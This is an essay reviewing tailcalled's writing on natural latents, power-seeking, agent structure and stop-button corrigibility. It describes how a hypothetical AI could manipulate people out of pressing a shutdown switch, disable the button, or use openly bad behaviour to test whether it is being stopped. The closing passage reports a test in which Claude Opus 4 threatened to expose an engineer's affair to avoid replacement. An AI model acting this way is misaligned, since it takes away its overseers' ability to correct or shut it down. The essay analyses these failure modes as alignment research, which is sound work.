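tailcalled's objection was about relevance. They expected realistic learners to end up with "a fractal of latents", most of which anyone interpreting an AI system would want to ignore, and they saw nothing in the theory that picks out the few that matter. One of the theory's authors replied that some latent variables cover much more of the world than others. The common features of cats appear wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome appears only in that cat's cells, so the first is more likely to be relevant to any given decision. Knowing that this cat is nearby would change the judgement.

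tailcalled was not satisfied. What cats have in common, they answered, need not be what matters most about cats, which may be their total effect on the ecosystem. A mouse has to avoid the cat every time, and not just learn to recognise it by the fifth encounter. This is a fair criticism if somebody hopes to use natural latents to find dangerous concepts, since the theorem concerns translation and has no measure of stakes. It leaves the theorem itself untouched.

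In an argument about a disputed psychological category, tailcalled's opponent held that a category is natural if close observation supports it, as with a species of tree that most people confuse with its shrubby form. tailcalled replied that if only a handful of people can observe something that closely, public discussion needs concepts that everyone else can use. The theorem similarly applies only where both learners make the same predictions about the same observations. An AI system that sees far more than people do may form concepts that the theorem does not cover.

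### Do trained models agree?

Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence already favours convergence. They argue that children learn words from a few examples, so they must have most of the candidate concepts before they hear the word. Engineers can also merge separate neural networks and get one that works. They also cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. But these networks learn from similar photographs, text and code, nearly all made by people, so their agreement could reflect the shared data as much as the structure of the world.

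A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction is one concept. The list can have many more directions than the vector has dimensions, which singular value decomposition doesn't allow. tailcalled sketched a version that repeatedly finds the best-matching direction, subtracts it and encodes what is left. They expected it to reconstruct the vectors very well but to run slowly.

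In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether such lists are stable by training autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Since the model was identical each time, the differences came from the autoencoders. As with rotated factors, more than one set of features can describe the same data, and a feature with a convincing human label may be only one of several ways to divide it up.

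Networks can also differ from one another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the assumption that better performance implies better internal representation. It compares networks that produce the same image, some evolved through an open-ended search and others trained conventionally. The networks differed greatly inside, and the conventionally trained ones were much more disorganised. A network that draws a single picture is very different from a language model, but the result shows that identical behaviour does not guarantee shared concepts, which is why Wentworth and Lorell need the redundancy condition.

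tailcalled's own account of what networks learn would allow for both agreement and disagreement. It draws on shard theory, which describes a trained system's values as a collection of "shards", each active in particular situations. tailcalled suggested that LDSL explains where shards come from. The world contains a number of large, fairly distinct phenomena, and training lets each of them leave an imprint on the network. If so, separately trained models should agree about the largest phenomena in their data and differ over the small ones. Researchers could check this by removing one large phenomenon from the training data and seeing whether the matching features disappear. tailcalled still considered shard theory "kind of broken", because it doesn't consider that a network might push its shards towards particular outcomes.

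## What makes a system an agent, and how should its values be described?

A network that pushed its shards towards particular outcomes would be acting as an agent, so tailcalled's complaint about shard theory raises the question of what an agent is. Part of their answer predates LDSL. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tailcalled (2022) argues that general intelligence could not exist without instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to corner the copper market both need money and information, and both need to stay alive. Writers on AI risk usually treat instrumental convergence as a warning that a powerful AI system might gather resources or resist a shutdown whatever its goal was.

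The argument begins with the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that all algorithms do equally well on average over every possible task. tailcalled's example is a program that correctly answers a test with questions such as 2 + 2 and 3 × 2. For each possible task that awards a point per correct answer, there is another that deducts a point. Over ten questions the program scores 10 on one task and −10 on the other, so it averages zero, the same as leaving the page blank. The theorems matter little in practice because real tasks reward correct arithmetic far more often than they penalize it.

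Real tasks also share parts. If every goal needed its own algorithm, no method would be generally useful and general intelligence would not exist. tailcalled takes general intelligence to be a stock of methods for the subtasks that many goals share, including methods of calculation such as multiplying large matrices. Gaining and keeping power, which here covers resources, is one of those subtasks, so almost any highly capable system will be good at it.

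The same subtasks make AI worth building. An image classifier is useful only if it works on more than a single image. An AI would be more useful if it could earn money by itself, and tailcalled expects that a police state would pay for one that could break up rebellious social networks. Developers therefore want AI that seeks power, but how to direct its power-seeking remains an unsolved problem.

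In theory, an ideal agent picks the policy π with the highest expected utility, E[u | do(π)], where do(π) means carrying the policy out. Nobody can compute this for the real world, so researchers instead collect tricks for recurring problems, such as image networks that exploit the way light behaves. One of the most general tricks is to predict the consequences of different actions and search for a good action, which tailcalled calls consequentialism. In 2022 they expected it to be pervasive in capable systems, even if intelligence turned out to have no simple core.

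leogao, a commenter, agreed and thought this was a large part of why alignment is hard. The dangerous behaviour and the useful behaviour come from the same kind of thinking, so nobody can remove a faulty part. jacob_cannell also agreed, but disliked the term "power-seeking" and suggested "optionality-seeking", since people who make friends are also increasing their future options. He drew a hopeful conclusion. If many human goals depend on having options, an AI could serve people's long-term values without knowing what they are, by increasing people's power to act. He allowed that this leaves out short-term pleasures and doesn't settle whose power to increase. leogao doubted that it would help with alignment.

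Erik Jenner objected that the amount of power matters. An AI that builds nanotechnology needs laboratories and computers. Killing everyone who might interfere would slightly raise its chance of success, but nobody needs it to do that. tailcalled replied that "less power-seeking" describes the aim poorly, because a safe AI might control a great deal of infrastructure and not use it against people.

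The argument establishes that capable systems will tend to be *able* to gain power, but whether they will try to is a separate question. An image classifier, for example, relies on widely useful mathematics but has no tendency to acquire anything. tailcalled uses consequentialism to connect being able to gain power with trying to gain it, so the warning applies to systems that search for actions based on their results.

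### The causal backbone

LDSL led tailcalled to think that this picture should also include energy. They made the argument in *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, written around the time the sequence paused in August 2024. In the usual account, as they describe it, an agent is a part of the world behind a boundary, with channels that carry information in and out. tailcalled objected that an agent that attends only to information has far too much of it.

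They developed this into the causal backbone conjecture, which has three premises. The first is that the universe has limited resources, such as mass, energy, space and time, and everything that happens uses some of them. When two causes push in opposite directions, the one with more resources tends to win, "almost by definition". The second is that influence over these resources is very unequal. Most of the complexity in the world has almost no effect on where resources go, while a few things, such as the sun or the chip company NVIDIA, have an enormous one. The third is that the distribution sometimes shifts massively, and whoever relied on the old one and was not ready for the new one dies out or declines.

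From these premises, tailcalled infers that the world has a "universal backbone", made up of the paths that resources take and the things that can redirect them. An agent has to model the parts that affect it directly. But other agents model the backbone too, and their reactions make its parts depend on one another, so each agent has an incentive to model all of the largest things.

The conjecture is a response to the Gooder Regulator Theorem, John Wentworth's repair of an older result about control systems. As tailcalled states the theorem, anything that can solve a sufficiently rich set of tasks involving a system must contain a model of that system. The theorem depends on how rich the set of tasks is. Suppose a machine has a thousand switches. A controller that may have to act on any of them must keep track of all thousand, but a controller that only ever has to act on ten can ignore the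 other 990.

tailcalled had found that assumption "a bit fishy" from the start, but had dismissed the worry because an agent that is uncertain about its future might well have to prepare for anything. After LDSL they called the assumption disastrously wrong. A world with a few huge causes and countless tiny ones contains far too many details for any agent to track, and most of them will never matter to it. The conjecture replaces "model everything" with "model the largest flows of resources".

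This is a sensible correction, but the conjecture is unproven, and its first premise comes close to defining a resource as whatever wins. The step from the relevant parts to the top of the backbone is also doubtful, since a beetle does not track interest rates even if they determine whether someone cuts down its forest. tailcalled could answer that such beetles eventually die out, but plenty of species have lasted for millions of years with knowledge of little beyond their immediate surroundings.

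A commenter under *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* raised another objection, that free energy, the energy that can do work, matters rather than total energy. The oceans, for example, hold a vast amount of energy, but nearly all of it is unavailable. The commenter argued that free energy exists only in orderly states that are rich in information, and that learners notice those states quickly because they reduce uncertainty with so little effort. tailcalled discusses free energy in later notes, but if the commenter is right about learners, an agent looking for information would find the important energy anyway.

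### Utility functions and procedures

An agent's values are usually described as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for the agent to maximise. In an argument about virtue ethics, apparently in 2025, tailcalled objected that methods for inferring this function from behaviour assume the agent makes no systematic errors, and that this assumption fails once the agent's intelligence can vary.

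Suppose a chess player always overlooks attacks by knights. An observer who treats every move as deliberate will infer that the player likes losing pieces to knights. A utility function with that preference fits the player's past games perfectly. But if the player became more skilled, they would stop losing pieces this way, whereas a skilled player with that utility function would look for chances to do so.

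tailcalled accepted that a utility function always exists if the definition is broad enough. One can give a score of 1 to any history in which every action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. Any policy at all maximises that score. But the function only repeats the policy, and says nothing about what the system would do if it were smarter.

They then described a policy that a utility function describes poorly. The world has three variables, x, y and z. Most actions affect all three in complicated ways, but some set y directly. The policy is to copy a function of x to y and do nothing else. If x is an event and y is a log, this amounts to a virtue of sharing information. For example, a nurse might write down a patient's temperature. A utility function that rewarded agreement between the chart and the patient would also give the nurse a reason to keep the patient's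 temperature steady, so that the chart stayed right. The procedure "read the thermometer and write down the number" gives the nurse no such reason. tailcalled added that a procedure can include a step that predicts consequences and still be a procedure.

tailcalled's interlocutor insisted that there must be a utility function, and that virtue ethics takes virtue as known and asks people to pursue it. The interlocutor argued that if virtue consisted of eating ice cream, a more intelligent agent would get more ice cream and avoid making itself sick, so intelligence would serve virtue as it serves any other goal. tailcalled did not dispute this example but asked for an explicit algorithm that turns intelligence into virtuous behaviour, and the interlocutor had none.

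tailcalled had none either. They admitted that they had tried hard to find a non-consequentialist method and had failed. Consequentialism has a general recipe, which is to predict the result of each action, score the results and take the best, and better predictions lead directly to better choices. A copying procedure has no obvious use for extra intelligence once it copies correctly. So tailcalled's examples show that procedures can describe some behaviour better, but the interlocutor's view has the advantage for any system that has to handle new problems.

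In a later comment, tailcalled wrote that AI safety as a field rests on the fear that consequentialism is a powerful but hard-to-align way of turning intelligence into agency, and called this "basically wrong". Defenders of this view cite coherence theorems, according to which an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises a utility function. tailcalled answered that a system can be nearly consistent and still not be agentic at all. That is a fair point about the theorems, but it falls far short of showing that a system which does search for good consequences would be harmless.

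### Human control as a causal effect

Corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, is especially hard to express as a preference about outcomes. In 2021 another researcher suggested ranking "I press the switch and the AI turns off" above "I press the switch and it stays on". tailcalled replied that this requires only that the two events coincide. An AI could satisfy it by manipulating the person into never pressing the switch. People want their own decision to *cause* the shutdown.

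tailcalled's *Stop button* (2021) turns this into a utility function:

U = B_s + V_f

B means that somebody or something presses the stop button and the AI shuts down soon afterwards. V is whatever utility function the AI had before, which may be unsafe. The subscripts mark counterfactuals, which are imagined changes to the world. B_s is the value of B if a person tries to press the button, and V_f is the value of V if nobody tries. The AI works these out by running its model of the world twice, each time overriding what people want and letting everything else follow from that change.

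With invented scores from 0 to 1 for each term, the effect is easy to see.

| What the AI does | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and leaves the button usable | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Works, but disables the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses the button itself at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI also gains nothing by persuading or frightening people, because the calculation fixes their wishes in advance.

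tailcalled listed several flaws. The AI might spy on people to learn whether they want to press the button, and it would have a reason to keep them alive even in terrible conditions. It would also have no reason to connect its other projects to the button. *Stop button* includes a table of scenarios, in one of which the AI shuts down on request while its drones carry on and kill everyone. Both terms are still high.

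Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic problem in the comments. tailcalled proposed training the AI in simulations where people's wish to stop it never depends on what it does, but real people react to what an AI does. An intelligent system would notice the difference and conclude that it had left training. It would then be in what machine learning calls an out-of-distribution situation, for which its training gave no guarantees.

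tailcalled answered that training would never reward the AI for learning that it can influence people's wish to stop it. Soares replied that abilities generalise. Evolution never rewarded anybody for inventing condoms, but it did reward general problem-solving, and problem-solvers invented them. In the same way, an AI that learned cause and effect from everything else it saw would suspect that people respond to its actions. After a long exchange Soares thought the proposal had "the core of a good idea", though he noted that somebody could exploit such an AI by betting with it on whether people would shut it down after it did something frightening.

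Within weeks tailcalled had largely conceded the point for anything more complicated than a stop button. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI that orders food for a meetup. In each round of training, the designers secretly pick a dish, make simulated people ask for it, and reward the AI if those people get it. The AI listens to people only because their words are evidence of the secret dish. At a real meetup, someone objects to the meat just after the AI suggests it. After this happens a few times, the AI can infer that its suggestions are causing the objections. The objections are then no longer evidence of a secret dish, so the AI has no reason to respect them.

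More training would not easily fix this. Suppose that, by chance, one in ten of the AI's suggestions in training comes just before a matching objection. Five such coincidences in a row would then happen about once in 100,000 tries. An AI that began to ignore people after five in a row would lose almost nothing in training, but at a real meetup it might reach five quickly. tailcalled still thought the stop button itself could work, because the AI would shut down at the first sign that somebody wanted it to and so would see very little of people's reactions.

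Their next attempt, in a short note probably from January 2022, combined counterfactuals with ordinary conditions:

U = Control(S) + Control(F)

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C]

S is the condition that people really do want to press the button, F is the condition that they don't, and C stands for either one. E[B_s | C] and E[V_f | C] are the expected values of B_s and V_f among the situations in which C holds. Control(C) is therefore high if, in those situations, people could stop the AI by wanting to and let it run by not wanting to. The lower-case s and f still denote counterfactual changes to people's wishes, while S and F only select situations that arise naturally. In two of the four terms, E[B_s | S] and E[V_f | F], people already have the wish that the counterfactual would give them, so the AI's model has to change much less.

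tailcalled soon found a case that worried them. Suppose the AI seizes the button and starts mass-producing paperclips in full view. Under S, people quickly want to stop it. The AI can then check whether they actually try. If they do, it shuts down, and if a counterfactual is holding them back, it carries on with V. Bad behaviour has become a cheap test of which case it is in.

The F term does discourage this. F requires that people *don't* want to stop an AI that is openly running amok. tailcalled could imagine this only in some extreme event, such as a black hole swallowing the Earth, which would score badly on V. Since U weights the two conditions equally, the F term matters as much as the S term however unlikely F is. The AI would therefore behave well to avoid being in a world with a black hole. tailcalled did not consider this sane reasoning and wanted a principled fix, but did not offer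 one in the note.

In later comments, tailcalled is more doubtful about corrigibility as a goal. An AI that follows anything resembling an instruction is easy for strangers to hijack, which would be disastrous in a car or a military drone. tailcalled thought a machine might obey a commander as a soldier does if it relied on that commander for information and supplies. They asked for one example of a person who chose to be corrigible to someone less knowledgeable whom they did not depend on.

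### Will AI systems become agents?

After LDSL, tailcalled also came to expect much less of AI. In one note, tailcalled proposed that language models are hard to interpret because they "cannot do very much", and considered three jobs for a model. A good map leaves out nearly everything, but a language model learns to reproduce as much information as it can. A good controller gives a system a small push when it will matter, and a language model would detect such moments only by accident. A good programmer writes code that runs without getting stuck, while a model writes text that looks like code. tailcalled argued that people therefore use these models briefly and don't build anything large out of repeated use.

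In another thread, apparently from 2025, tailcalled wrote that they mostly no longer believed in existential risk from AI. They would not say why, because they thought explaining would increase the few risks they still found plausible. They added that neither reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, nor any other "AI-centered agency" would ever become very agentic. This is a sharp change from 2022, when they had named reinforcement learning as one way researchers were building general consequentialist algorithms. In a separate list of predictions, they expected AI to remain little more than a flexible interface to text, though they later said events could go many other ways.

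tailcalled's claim that language models can't really be used repeatedly to make something large has not held up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of task AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR measured length by how long the tasks take skilled people. The finding counts against the claim because an agent completes a long task by calling the same model repeatedly, with each step building on the last.

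The prediction about agency is harder to test, because tailcalled set no threshold for "very agentic" and the word "ever" has no deadline. But the AI company Anthropic described a relevant case in its system card for the model Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). In a test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the test is poor evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but much better evidence of what such a system can do. Putting pressure on somebody who stands in the way serves many different goals, and it follows from tailcalled's 2022 argument that a capable system will be good at it.
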